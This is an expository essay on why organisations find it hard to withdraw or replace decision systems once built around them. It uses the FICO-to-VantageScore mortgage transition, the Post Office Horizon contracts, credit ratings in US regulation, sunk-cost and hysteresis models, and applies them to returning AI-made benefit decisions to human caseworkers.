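In July 2025 FHFA changed its approach and announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. This arrangement, known as multi-homing, removed the need to switch together. Once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted both scores, a lender could switch early and still sell them its loans. The rollout began in April 2026 with a limited group of 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*, and opened to all approved lenders on 9 September.

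Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also addressed the lack of historical data. In July 2024 they published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of loans bought since April 2013, so investors could see how well the new model would have predicted defaults. But in June 2026 the securities market was still working on comparisons with Classic FICO, as Sinnock (2026) reported in *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores*.

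Adoption was slow at first and then very fast. VantageScore accounted for about 6% of the two companies' new business in the third quarter of 2026, according to *FICO loses 'meaningful' market share to VantageScore in the third quarter* (Kingsley, 2026). By VantageScore's own figures, its share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

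Some of this growth probably came from competition between lenders. On 30 September Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aligned their upfront fees, so the same score now carries the same fee whichever model produced it. If a borrower scores higher on VantageScore, a lender that uses it can offer a better price. A lender that stays with Classic FICO may now lose that customer, whereas until 2026 lenders had to stay with it because the main buyers would not accept the loan otherwise. Fees can't explain all the growth, because 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system already included a VantageScore in September, before the fees changed, as Bolivar (2026) reported in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*.

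Classic FICO is still in use. On 24 November 2026 FHFA announced a pilot of FICO 10T for December 2027 and a limited rollout for April 2028. Baynes (2026) reported in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* that wider use of FICO 10T and the retirement of Classic FICO would follow in September 2028. If these tentative dates hold, replacing Classic FICO will have taken ten years from the 2018 law.

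### The price of an easier exit

VantageScore, which stands to gain from full adoption, has promoted two estimates of the savings. The earlier, from a study by Deep Future Analytics, was nearly $649 million in the first year, according to National Mortgage News' *FHFA VantageScore savings sized up, FICO expands in mortgage*. The later was nearly $1 billion. Neither is an estimate of the cost of switching.

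Letting lenders choose creates its own problem, because they can pick whichever score is higher. If a borrower scores 700 on one model and 740 on the other, the lender submits the 740, and the loan joins a group that investors regard as safer. Milliman's *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting* (2025), based on more than 45 million mortgages, estimated that default rates among borrowers with similar scores would be about 30% higher on average. Much of that increase comes from putting the same borrowers into higher score groups, so it doesn't mean that 30% more people would default.

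Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would also collect less in fees. One executive, quoted by HousingWire, estimated that always choosing the higher score would have reduced their fees on mortgages made between 2013 and 2023 from about $110 billion to $93 billion. Most of the $17 billion difference would go to borrowers and lenders, unless the two companies raised their fees to recover it. FHFA foresaw the problem in 2017, when it considered requiring lenders to use one score for at least a year, which would have protected accuracy by making it harder to switch.

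### Why the decision did not go back to loan officers

The reform replaced one credit score with others, so algorithms kept their authority. They might have kept it even if credit scores had been dropped altogether, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also have automated underwriting systems, which weigh income, assets and debts and recommend whether a loan qualifies. By 2017 both systems could assess people with no credit score. FHFA reported that the systems predicted defaults more precisely than credit scores alone.

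Network effects make it harder for the mortgage market to stop using credit scores than to replace one score with another. An investor who has never met the borrower can price a loan from a score, but would find it hard to price one from a loan officer's judgement that the borrower is reliable. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could calculate new scores for millions of old loans. Asking loan officers to judge the same applications again would take an enormous amount of work, and the officers would have to do it without knowing which borrowers had defaulted.

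Lenders that keep their loans instead of selling them are the exception. At the 2023 convention, a FICO vice president pointed out that these lenders can use whatever measure they like. They could give more of the decision back to people without waiting for the rest of the market, because they don't need a buyer to understand how the decision was made.

### Network effects among AI models

Most uses of current AI models have much weaker network effects than a credit score. If an official uses one model to draft a letter, the recipient can read it without using the same model. Companies commonly use several models, for example by sending difficult work to an expensive model and routine work to a cheap one. Several of OpenAI's competitors, including Google and DeepSeek, accept requests written in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can sometimes change supplier by editing a few lines of code.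 A company can try a rival on one task while keeping its old model for the rest, so it doesn't need 43% of other companies to switch first.

Customer loyalty is poor evidence of a network effect. A company may keep the same model for years, even when a competitor charges less, because it likes the results or has built its own software around the model. A better test is to ask what a customer would lose if all the supplier's other customers left overnight. A telephone subscriber would have nobody to call. A company using an AI model would get the same answers the next morning, though the supplier would have less money for improvements.

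The answer changes when other organisations rely on a model's output as a shared measure. Suppose insurers, lenders and investors all agreed to price buildings' flood risk using one AI system's ratings. A lender that preferred another system would face the same problem mortgage lenders faced with Classic FICO, even if the other system cost less and predicted better.

### Open standards for connecting AI to tools

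Open standards make it easier to replace one AI model with another. One example is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google adopted the following year. The owner of a tool, such as a land registry's database, writes one program that lists the tool's functions for any compatible AI application and passes requests to the tool. Connecting 5 AI applications to 40 tools could take 200 separate connectors without a standard, but with the protocol it takes 45 programs, one for each application and each tool. A sixth application needs only one more program to reach all 40 tools.

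The same standard can strengthen the network effect of using AI agents in general. More agents give tool owners a reason to adapt their tools, and more adapted tools make every agent more useful. No single AI supplier captures this gain, so it doesn't make replacing one supplier with another harder. But caseworkers deciding claims by hand get little of it, so an agency that returns to them gives up more as the number of adapted tools grows.

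Going back from AI to caseworkers is harder than switching to another AI system, especially if other organisations have closed the channels that people used. Suppose a benefits agency checks claims against records at 50 other bodies, and 40 of them close their telephone desks because AI agents now make nearly all the requests. A new AI system could still reach all 50 bodies, but caseworkers could telephone only 10. They could send requests to the other 40 through ordinary software, but someone would have to write it and train them to use it. Reopening the desks would be harder, since few bodies would staff one for a single agency. Agencies that all wanted to return to caseworkers might therefore each wait for the others to go first.

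## Infrastructure, contracts and rules built around the system

The benefits agency doesn't control other bodies' telephone desks, but when those desks close, it loses one way to take authority back from the AI system. The agency also makes going back harder by adding complements to the system. Its payment software reads the system's decisions, its managers plan staffing around them, and its lawyers write the system into contracts.

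### Technical interrelatedness

Paul David used "technical interrelatedness" to mean that the parts of a production process must fit together, so the gain from changing one part depends on the others. In his account of QWERTY, the parts were the keyboard and the typist's memory of the key layout.

*The Landscape and the Machine* (David, 1971) is about mechanical reapers on Victorian farms. The reapers needed level ground, but British farmers had ploughed many fields into ridges so that rain would run off along the furrows. To use a reaper on such a field, someone first had to level it and lay underground drains. The tenant farmer would have bought the reaper, but a landlord owned the field. The price of the reaper was therefore only part of the cost of using it, and no single person could decide to pay the whole cost.

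Similarly, an agency that wants its caseworkers back may have to pay for more than their salaries. The other costs depend on whether people or another AI system will take over, as these invented examples show.

| What the agency has built | If another AI system takes over | If caseworkers take over |
|---|---|---|
| Payment software that reads the system's decision codes | The new system must produce the same codes | Caseworkers need a screen for entering the codes |
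| A security approval that names the product | The agency needs a new approval | The agency no longer needs the approval |
| A claim form designed for automated reading | The form can probably stay | The agency may have to redesign it |
| A staff of 20 trained for unusual cases | The staff can stay as it is | The staff must grow to about 200 |
| A contract promising decisions within the hour | The new system can probably meet it | The agency must renegotiate |
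| A law that requires an automated assessment | The law can stay | The legislature must amend it |

Most of these complements are a bigger obstacle to withdrawing the AI system than to replacing it with another. The security approval is an exception, because it delays a switch to a rival AI system but not a return to caseworkers. Armed forces face a stricter version of the same problem when they have to recertify a system after changing the model inside it.

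### How the fit grows with use

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, put this accumulation into an equation. They describe an organisation that sends each task to whichever person or system seems most useful. As one system takes on more tasks, managers redesign dashboards around its outputs and cut staff, the procedures for exceptions decay, and other software comes to expect machine-made inputs. The equation is

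*m*(*t* + 1) = *m*(*t*) + *δs*(*t*),

where *m* is how well the surrounding processes fit the system, *s* is the system's share of the tasks, and *δ* is how strongly a year's use changes the fit.

Suppose the fit, *m*, starts at 1 and *δ* is 0.5. If the benefits agency gives the AI system 20% of its claims in the first year, then 40%, 60% and 80%, *m* rises to 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2. The last year adds four times as much as the first. For *m* to rise by 0.25 in the first year, the system would have to handle half of that year's claims, so an agency can run a small pilot without changing much around it.

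In Shu and Wei's model, a system's usefulness is its quality divided by its cost, plus *η* times *m*, where *m* is the system's fit and *η* is the weight given to fit. Suppose quality divided by cost is 5 and *η* is 4. As *m* rises from 1 to 2 over the four years, the system's usefulness rises from 9 to 13, even though the system itself has not improved. A newcomer with a fit of 1 would have matched the system at the start with a quality-to-cost ratio of 5. It now needs a ratio of 9, which is 80% higher.

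The equation leaves out the decay of unused procedures, which Shu and Wei describe. It applies to people as well as to AI systems, and in this example the caseworkers decide the other 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the claims. Those shares also add up to 200%, so the caseworkers' fit would rise by as much as the AI system's. It would then stay at that level permanently, even after the caseworkers stopped deciding claims.

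One remedy is to let a quarter of the existing fit disappear each year unless use renews it. Caseworkers who decided every claim would then settle at a fit of 2, but over the same four years their fit would fall to about 1.2. This version is closer to the agency's situation, because returning to caseworkers becomes a worse option while the AI system is taking over.

Shu and Wei's model is theoretical, and they acknowledge that it still needs calibrating for particular sectors. An organisation can influence *δ*. If the agency keeps a claim form that people can read and makes its payment software accept decisions from any source, *δ* might be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and *m* would reach only 1.2 after four years.

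### Horizon, the software the Post Office could not leave

The UK Post Office has strong reasons to remove Horizon, the system that runs the tills and accounts in its branches, and has spent years trying to do so. The Japanese company Fujitsu has supplied Horizon since 1999. It is ordinary accounting software, not AI, but for years the Post Office relied on its figures in practice to decide whether money was missing from a branch. Faults in the software produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office held subpostmasters, the people who run branches, personally liable for them. Prosecutors charged hundreds of subpostmasters with theft, fraud or false accounting. Wise (2026), in *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*, put the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000.

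In 2019 the High Court confirmed that Horizon was prone to errors, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*. The Post Office was still using it in late 2026, after several attempts to drop Horizon or Fujitsu.

One early plan to replace Horizon in the branches divided the work among several suppliers, including IBM, Atos and Accenture. The Post Office abandoned the plan, and a person who worked on Post Office IT at the time told Computer Weekly that IBM received millions of pounds after the cancellation.

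Another plan was to keep the software but move it out of Fujitsu's data centres. When the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract for £42.5 million in 2021, it expected to move Horizon to Amazon's cloud by 2023, according to the technology news site The Stack. The move failed for technical reasons, and the old data centres had to last longer than planned. The Stack later reported a £36 million extension that covered "fortification" of those centres, which meant the Post Office was investing in equipment it had intended to abandon.

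The most ambitious plan was to build a new system in-house, New Branch IT (NBIT). The Post Office meant to finish it by March 2024 for £200 million, but the expected cost rose to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. In 2024 the Post Office's former transformation chief told the public inquiry into the scandal that branches would start receiving NBIT in June 2026 at the earliest, and that Horizon would run until the end of 2028. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* also reported that the Post Office had asked Fujitsu for up to five more years, for up to £180 million.

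In July 2025 the Post Office gave up on NBIT and turned to outside suppliers. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* valued the new contracts at £492 million, with £322.8 million for a company to take over running Horizon and £169.2 million for new software.

Fujitsu's contract kept growing. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a notice published in March, lists a cost of £63 million for the year to March 2026, including £21 million to repair old technology. In a notice with the same title that November, the Post Office extended the contract to March 2027 for another £41 million and warned that it might need a further 6 to 12 months. It valued the whole contract at £2.479 billion, up from about £847 million originally. Some of that increase may reflect inflation and price adjustments.

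These sums help explain why the Post Office did not pay whatever a new system cost. The last two extensions averaged £52 million a year. If NBIT had cost £200 million and nothing to run, the Post Office would have recovered the money from Fujitsu's fees in about four years. At £2 billion, it would have needed 38 years. At that price, the case for replacing Horizon has to rest on the harm it does, which is much harder to put into a budget. More than half of the subpostmasters in a YouGov survey for the inquiry still had unexplained shortfalls. Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that redress for victims had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026. Most of the harm behind that redress, however, came from how the Post Office had used Horizon's figures years earlier.

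### What held Horizon in place

Fujitsu pressed the Post Office to prepare for its departure. In *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall*, Walton (2024), who ran the Post Office account at Fujitsu, escalated a complaint that the Post Office was not preparing and was concentrating on getting an extension. He asked it to appoint an exit manager. According to Computer Weekly, Fujitsu was willing to continue only if the Post Office had a viable plan for replacing Horizon.

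In the March 2025 notice, the Post Office blamed Horizon's design. It described Horizon as five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, all written in outdated programming languages. Similar products existed, but none met all its needs without a lot of extra development. Changing contractor would also mean moving data, retraining the business at short notice and paying for two operations at once. Horizon is an example of technical interrelatedness on a large scale, because changing the till also affects the banks whose customers withdraw cash at it.

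However, the Post Office had a legal reason to stress these difficulties, because it needed them to justify extending the contract without competition. It also wrote that it could not "simply hand this system over to another supplier". Four months later it invited bids to do roughly that, by taking over Horizon as it stood and stabilising it. Accenture won the contract, signed in June 2026 and is due to take over in summer 2027. A handover that was impossible before a contract deadline may therefore be possible with about a year's preparation.

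Poor management also contributed to the delay. Two former senior Post Office executives told the inquiry that NBIT lacked governance, and a better-run project might have succeeded despite the same old code and bank connections. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the delay complements alone caused. But the case does show that complements make bad management more expensive, because each failed project leaves the organisation paying for both the attempt and the old system.

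By late 2026 the Post Office had arranged to leave Fujitsu but was still using Horizon. The agreed handover dates are in summer 2027, after the current extension expires. According to a Mirror headline of 10 November, listed on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, Fujitsu was in line for another £24.8 million. Accenture will run the existing software while it helps to build the new system. In August 2026, according to its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office was still working out when the new tills would reach its 11,500 branches.

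The Post Office is already building contracts and connected services around its next supplier. In February 2026 it gave Accenture a contract for other IT services without competition, saying that only Accenture could do the work while safely keeping those services running. It described the connections between the services as "tightly coupled".

Full withdrawal would mean running the branches without such software, which is hardly practical when they serve customers of more than 30 banks. But the Post Office can withdraw Horizon's authority over subpostmasters without withdrawing the software. It can keep using Horizon to sell stamps while refusing to treat its balance as proof that someone owes money. It has partly done so. The wrongful convictions ended in 2015, and the extension it agreed in November 2024 removed Fujitsu's duty to support prosecutions. Still, subpostmasters told the inquiry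 that they had lived for years with disputed debts. To let people decide again whether a subpostmaster owes money, the Post Office needs investigators who can establish what happened in a branch without relying on Horizon's figures.

An agency could separate the tasks of an AI system that decides benefit claims in the same way. If the system also gathers documents and calculates payments, the agency could keep it for those tasks and let caseworkers decide who qualifies. That would be cheaper than removing the whole system, provided that the caseworkers could check its output.

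### When rules depend on the system

Public procurement law helped keep Fujitsu in place. Under the UK rule that the Post Office used, a public body may add to a contract without a new competition if changing contractor is impractical for economic or technical reasons and the addition is worth no more than 50% of the original contract. The Post Office measured each extension separately. The £63 million extension was 7.4% of the original value and the £41 million extension was 4.8%, so both were well under the limit, although the contract had almost tripled in value. The rule has a sensible purpose, since without an extension the branches might have had no working tills. But it also makes the legal case for keeping a supplier stronger when its system is harder to replace.

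Lawmakers sometimes write a private company's judgements into regulation. US lawmakers did this with credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's give to bonds. A committee of analysts, not a machine, usually decides a rating, but the case is still a good test of how long a government needs to remove a decision-maker from its rules.

American bank regulators began relying on credit ratings in the 1930s, when they stopped banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Other regulators followed, and ratings came to determine what money market funds could buy and how much capital banks needed. Even an investor who thought a rating worthless had to take it into account, because the rules depended on it.

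The rating agencies then gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave every federal agency one year to review its use of credit ratings. Each agency then had to remove the references and choose another standard of creditworthiness. Removing the references took longer than the reviews. The SEC removed ratings from its rules on brokers' capital at the end of 2013 and from those on money market funds in 2015. It did not remove them from Regulation M, which restricts trading during a securities offering, until June 2023, almost 13 years after the Act.

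A regulator can delete a reference to a credit rating in a few words, but it then has to decide who or what will make the judgement instead. For money market funds, the SEC made the fund's board responsible for finding that an investment carried minimal credit risk, which resembles withdrawal. For Regulation M, it moved the decision from analysts to a formula, which resembles replacement. It exempted bonds whose issuer had less than a 0.055% chance of defaulting within a year, as estimated by a mathematical model.

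People kept using credit ratings after they were removed from the rules. Banks may still consult them when judging a bond, and many private investment contracts still refer to them. Congress had no way to make investors build their own credit departments when it ended the legal requirement to use ratings.

Legislators who write AI into law could avoid some of this work by describing the task instead of the tool. If a statute requires "a decision with written reasons within ten days", the agency can use caseworkers or any AI system that meets the standard. If it requires "an automated risk score", the agency can change suppliers but needs a new law to go back to people. A statute that names one company's product makes it hard to change suppliers as well as to go back to people.

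### Leaving a cloud provider

An AI system usually runs on computers that the customer rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, so a customer that changes AI supplier may also have to move its data and supporting software. In its 2025 decision on cloud services, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the UK market for basic cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. At a rate of 1% a year, with all customers equally likely to switch, about 90% would still be with their first provider after ten years.

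Some of these customers may be satisfied, but the authority also found obstacles to switching. Providers charge customers for moving data out, and programmers who have built software around one provider's special features must rewrite it for another.

The EU Data Act, whose main provisions took effect in September 2025, aims to reduce these obstacles. Cloud providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. They must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. The Act is due to ban all switching charges from 12 January 2027.

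The Data Act's rules should make it cheaper to move data, but the customer still has to adapt its software. If a move costs a company £100,000 in transfer charges and £2 million in programming, abolishing the charges saves less than 5%. The Act also does little for an agency that wants to go back to using caseworkers, because the caseworkers could use the same cloud as the AI system and the agency would have no particular need to leave it.

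### A warning about Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese AI models. In a report covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they forecast that removing the models later would be painful and take years. Their examples of such companies included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and their forecast supports their case for acting early.

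Whether they are right depends on what each company has built. A company that only sends questions to a Chinese model through a standard connection might replace it in days. One that has trained the model further on its own data would have to repeat that training with another model and check the results. A large organisation might also need months to find every product that contains the model, particularly if some products came from outside suppliers.

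Companies can download these models and run them on their own computers, so a Chinese developer cannot switch off the copies they already have. This gives companies time to prepare a replacement, but it lets them put the work off. The chairmen want American models to replace the Chinese ones, so even removing every Chinese model would leave the decisions with AI.

### Can AI make old software cheap to replace?

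Horizon was hard to replace largely because old code was difficult to rewrite, a task AI systems now do well. If an organisation can translate its software in weeks, the code built around a system should be a much smaller obstacle to replacing it.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations in which Google had to change the format of identification numbers throughout its code. Three developers made 595 code changes over twelve months, and an AI model generated about 74% of them. The developers estimated that using the model halved the time the work took. Also in 2025, Airbnb's engineers used AI to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another. They finished in six weeks, after estimating that the work would take a year and a half by hand.

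In 2026, for example, Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, used AI to translate part of the browser from one programming language, C++, to another, Rust. The translation came to about 25,000 lines of code and took about two weeks. Kling estimated that it would have taken several months by hand. The new code had to give exactly the same output as the old, and it caused no failures in tens of thousands of tests.

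All three comparisons rely on estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, since nobody did it both ways. The estimated time savings are still large enough to matter, and AI models have improved considerably since Google and Airbnb took their measurements. Older studies of software therefore probably overstate what reversal would cost for projects starting now.

The engineers on these projects could tell whether the new code was correct. Kling, for example, could compare it with the old program. The Post Office cannot rely on that check, because a perfect copy of Horizon would include its errors. It first has to establish what each transaction should have done. Likewise, if a new system for deciding benefit claims matched the old one's outputs, it would repeat any wrongful refusals.

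Programming is also only part of the cost of replacing software. Suppose replacing the benefits agency's connected software would cost $20 million, with $8 million for programming and $12 million for testing, moving data, training staff and running both systems at once. If AI cuts the programming cost by 90%, the total falls by only 36%, to $12.8 million. AI may reduce some of the other costs too, for example by writing tests, but it can't shorten a legal notice period or make a partner agency accept a new file format.

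Cheap programming can also lead an organisation to build more around its AI system. If connecting the system to another database used to cost $100,000 and now costs $5,000, the organisation may build 50 connections instead of two. It then spends $250,000 instead of $200,000 and has 50 connections to maintain or replace. In Shu and Wei's equation, AI may raise *δ* while making each complement cheaper to change.

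Schieferdecker (2026) argued in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that new path dependencies arise as AI takes over software production, because control over the tools and knowledge needed to produce software becomes more important. An organisation whose staff no longer understand its code might easily leave one AI supplier, but only by using another AI system to do the work.

For this reason, cheaper migration helps an agency replace an AI system much more than it helps the agency withdraw one. In the earlier example, going back to caseworkers would cost the benefits agency $60 million. If $5 million of that is for software, AI can save at most that $5 million, and the agency still has to pay the other $55 million. AI could also help it recover the rules from old code, write a manual and build a screen for entering decisions. But before switching the AI system off, the agency would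 still have to hire and train 180 more caseworkers and test whether they could decide 4,000 claims a week using the manual and screen.

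## Sunk investment and the cost of going back

When the benefits agency decides whether to switch off its AI system, it should count the cost of hiring and training caseworkers, because it hasn't spent that money yet. If it spent $60 million installing the system, that money is a *sunk cost*, which it can't recover whether it keeps the system or not. A rational director would compare only the future costs and benefits of each choice.

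Past spending affects whether organisations reverse a decision. Sometimes this is sensible, because a director who removes an AI system and then regrets it must pay to install it again. Spending on equipment that works with only one supplier also gives that supplier more bargaining power. But people may continue with a failing project because they don't want to admit that they wasted money.

### Why the agency may stay put

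*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) works out when a firm should enter or leave a market if both moves cost money and its product's price changes unpredictably. The benefits agency faces a similar problem. Suppose, with new figures, that installing the AI system costs $60 million, and removing it and rebuilding the caseworker staff costs $40 million. The agency pays 5% interest. Let the system's gain be the amount by which the yearly value of its work exceeds that of the caseworkers' work, after running costs and the harm from mistakes.

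Borrowing $60 million to install the system costs $3 million a year, so the agency installs it only if the annual gain is above $3 million. Borrowing $40 million to remove the system costs $2 million a year, so the agency removes it only if it is more than $2 million a year worse than the caseworkers. If the annual gain is between −$2 million and $3 million, the agency keeps whatever it has. Economists call this *hysteresis*, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause.

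For example, suppose the gain is $4 million when the agency installs the system, and a change in the law then lowers it to −$1 million. The agency keeps the system. A neighbouring agency with the same kinds of claims, which had not installed the system before the law changed, keeps its caseworkers. The two agencies now decide claims differently only because one bought early, even without increasing returns or network effects. Hysteresis can also work against AI, since at a gain of $2 million the neighbour would still keep its caseworkers even though the system would do better.

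Uncertainty widens the range, because waiting can save the agency from an expensive mistake. Suppose the system is now $3 million a year worse than the caseworkers. In a year, a court ruling will make it either $7 million a year worse or $1 million a year better, permanently and with equal probability. If the agency removes the system now, it pays $40 million and saves an average of $3 million a year, which is worth $60 million at 5% interest, so it comes out $20 million ahead. If it waits, it bears another year of losses but pays for removal only if the ruling makes the system worse, in which case it spends $40 million to save $140 million. Waiting is therefore worth about $48 million on average, and the director should keep the system for now, even though its gain has fallen below −$2 million.

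In Dixit's model, prices never stop changing, so a firm always has something to wait for. The table applies this reasoning to the agency, assuming the gain follows a random walk and typically moves by about $1 million a year.

| Cost of installing and removing | Range if the gain is steady | Range if the gain is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million and $40 million | −$2 million to $3 million | −$5 million to $6 million |
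| $6 million and $4 million | −$0.2 million to $0.3 million | −$2.0 million to $2.1 million |

When the gain is uncertain, cutting both costs by 90% narrows the range by only about 60%. Dixit similarly found that hysteresis was significant even with small sunk costs. The lower row roughly matches a move between AI systems, which cost $5 million in the earlier example. Such a move is much easier than going back to caseworkers, but a director may still put it off until the rival system is about $2 million a year better.

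The kind of uncertainty also matters. According to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, another 1989 paper, the range tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but greater volatility doesn't have the same effect in every case. Well-established firms are more likely to leave if they expect a change in conditions to last. An agency should likewise be quicker to remove a system with a permanent fault than one with a fault the supplier will probably fix in the next version. Because AI companies release new versions so often, a director can nearly always find a reason to wait for the next one.

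The cheapest time to remove the system is when it needs new investment anyway. If the agency must pay $20 million for an upgrade to keep the system, removing it costs only $20 million more than keeping it. If the yearly gain from going back to caseworkers is steady, the agency would then do so once the system was $1 million a year worse than they were, rather than $2 million.

### Investments tied to one supplier

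The economist Oliver Williamson studied investments that lose much of their value outside one business relationship, a property known as *asset specificity*. Several AI suppliers may compete for the benefits agency's contract, but once the agency has spent $10 million adapting its files and training its staff to work with supplier A, the others no longer compete on equal terms. Suppose A and B both charge $20 million a year, switching to B would cost another $10 million, and the agency plans five years ahead. A can then raise its price by up to $2 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving.

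*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) draws on the economist Paul Klemperer's work on how such switching costs give firms market power over their existing customers. It also cites Farrell and Shapiro's research on an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which firms compete hard for new customers and profit from them later. If supplier A gave the agency a $10 million discount at the start, the agency would be no poorer over the five years, but leaving would be just as hard.

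Supplier A's power over the agency depends on the agency's cheapest alternative. If the agency can switch to supplier B for $5 million, A can't exploit the much larger cost of going back to caseworkers, because the agency would switch to B first. Competition between AI suppliers can therefore protect an agency from high prices without making it easier for people to take over the decisions.

A contract can cap the price, but it can't easily specify how hard a supplier must work to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model of this problem, in which an AI supplier first chooses how open its system will be to inspection and how much effort to put into reducing harm. The customer then chooses how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can use the evidence from monitoring to penalise the supplier, and the customer can use it to demand compensation or threaten to leave. If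 leaving is expensive, that threat is weak, so the customer has less reason to monitor. The regulator then gets less evidence, and the supplier has less reason to fix faults.

In the model, the customer's power to act on evidence is divided by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. In a numerical example, the probability of harm is 60% if the supplier makes no effort to prevent it. The supplier's effort reduces this to 37% when *s* is 9 and to 27% when *s* is 1. Setting *s* to zero in the same equations gives about 21%. Switching costs therefore make the problem worse, but the supplier would make too little effort even without them.

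Burnat and Davidson found that strong independent audits could solve the problem at any level of switching cost, because the evidence would no longer depend on the customer. They warn that an audit can become a formality if the auditor and the supplier both benefit from only appearing rigorous. Their model includes only one supplier, and its numbers are illustrative, not taken from real contracts.

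If making it easier to change suppliers led them to fix more faults, AI systems would improve relative to caseworkers, and agencies would have less reason to return the decisions to people. That would be welcome if the systems really were safer.

An AI system's stored memory of its users can also tie a customer to one supplier. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes the imbalance that arises when one side can record and recall a shared history far better than the other. It lists dependence among the ways that memory gives a company power. In one of its examples, a customer disputes a decision such as a refused loan, and the provider cites old conversations that the customer has no comparable record of. The paper is conceptual and offers propositions for other researchers to test.

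For the benefits agency, the memory might include six years of corrections by supervisors, such as instructions on how to treat the income of seasonal workers. If these exist only inside the supplier's system, a successor would have to learn them from scratch. But if the agency can export them as readable text, it can give them to a rival AI system or to newly hired caseworkers, which could make both replacement and withdrawal easier. Dorri and Zwick propose, among other remedies, giving both sides equal access to the records.

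### Throwing good money after bad

In 1981, US Senator Jeremiah Denton defended the unfinished Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by arguing that it would be wrong to stop a project in which the government had already invested $1.1 billion. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes this argument as an example of the sunk cost fallacy, though it acknowledges that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives. Since the $1.1 billion was gone either way, a sound argument would have compared the cost of finishing the waterway with the benefits of having it.

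Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk cost fallacy by randomly charging buyers of season tickets to a university theatre either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly. The final sample had only 54 people, so the result isn't strong evidence by itself, but it comes from people deciding how to spend their own evenings. It also suggests that the influence of a past payment can fade within months.

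Their other experiments used imaginary situations. In one, students imagined running a company that had nearly finished a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a competitor started selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane. In a version where the company had not yet started, only 10 of 60 said they would spend its last $1 million on building one. Part of this difference may reflect a preference for finishing things, since only the first plane was nearly complete.

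In another experiment, students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a better press from a bankrupt competitor for $10,000. If they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 said they would buy the press. If they had just spent the same amount on a new press of their own, only 43 of 81 would, although the bargain offered the same percentage improvement over what they had. Similarly, an agency that has just installed an AI system might reject a better one because buying it would make the first purchase look wasteful.

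Studying economics didn't seem to reduce the sunk cost effect. In a question about two ski trips that clashed, about a third of the students chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, and the proportion was similar whether or not they had taken an economics course.

In 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested the effect of personal responsibility by asking 240 undergraduates to make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that another executive had already chosen. All then saw how both had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Participants gave the most to the division funded earlier when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. This became known as *escalation of commitment*, and Staw attributed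 it to a need to justify the original decision.

Researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) tested people who were responsible for a bad choice and found no escalation. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) also found none, as its 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects.

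*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated Staw's experiment with 400 people. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | It had gone well | It had gone badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
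| Another executive | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

People did give more money to a division they had chosen themselves, but they gave that division less after bad news than after good news, the opposite of what Staw found. Being responsible for the first choice also increased funding when that choice had gone well and there was no mistake to justify. A simpler explanation is that people chose the division they thought was better and continued to think so.

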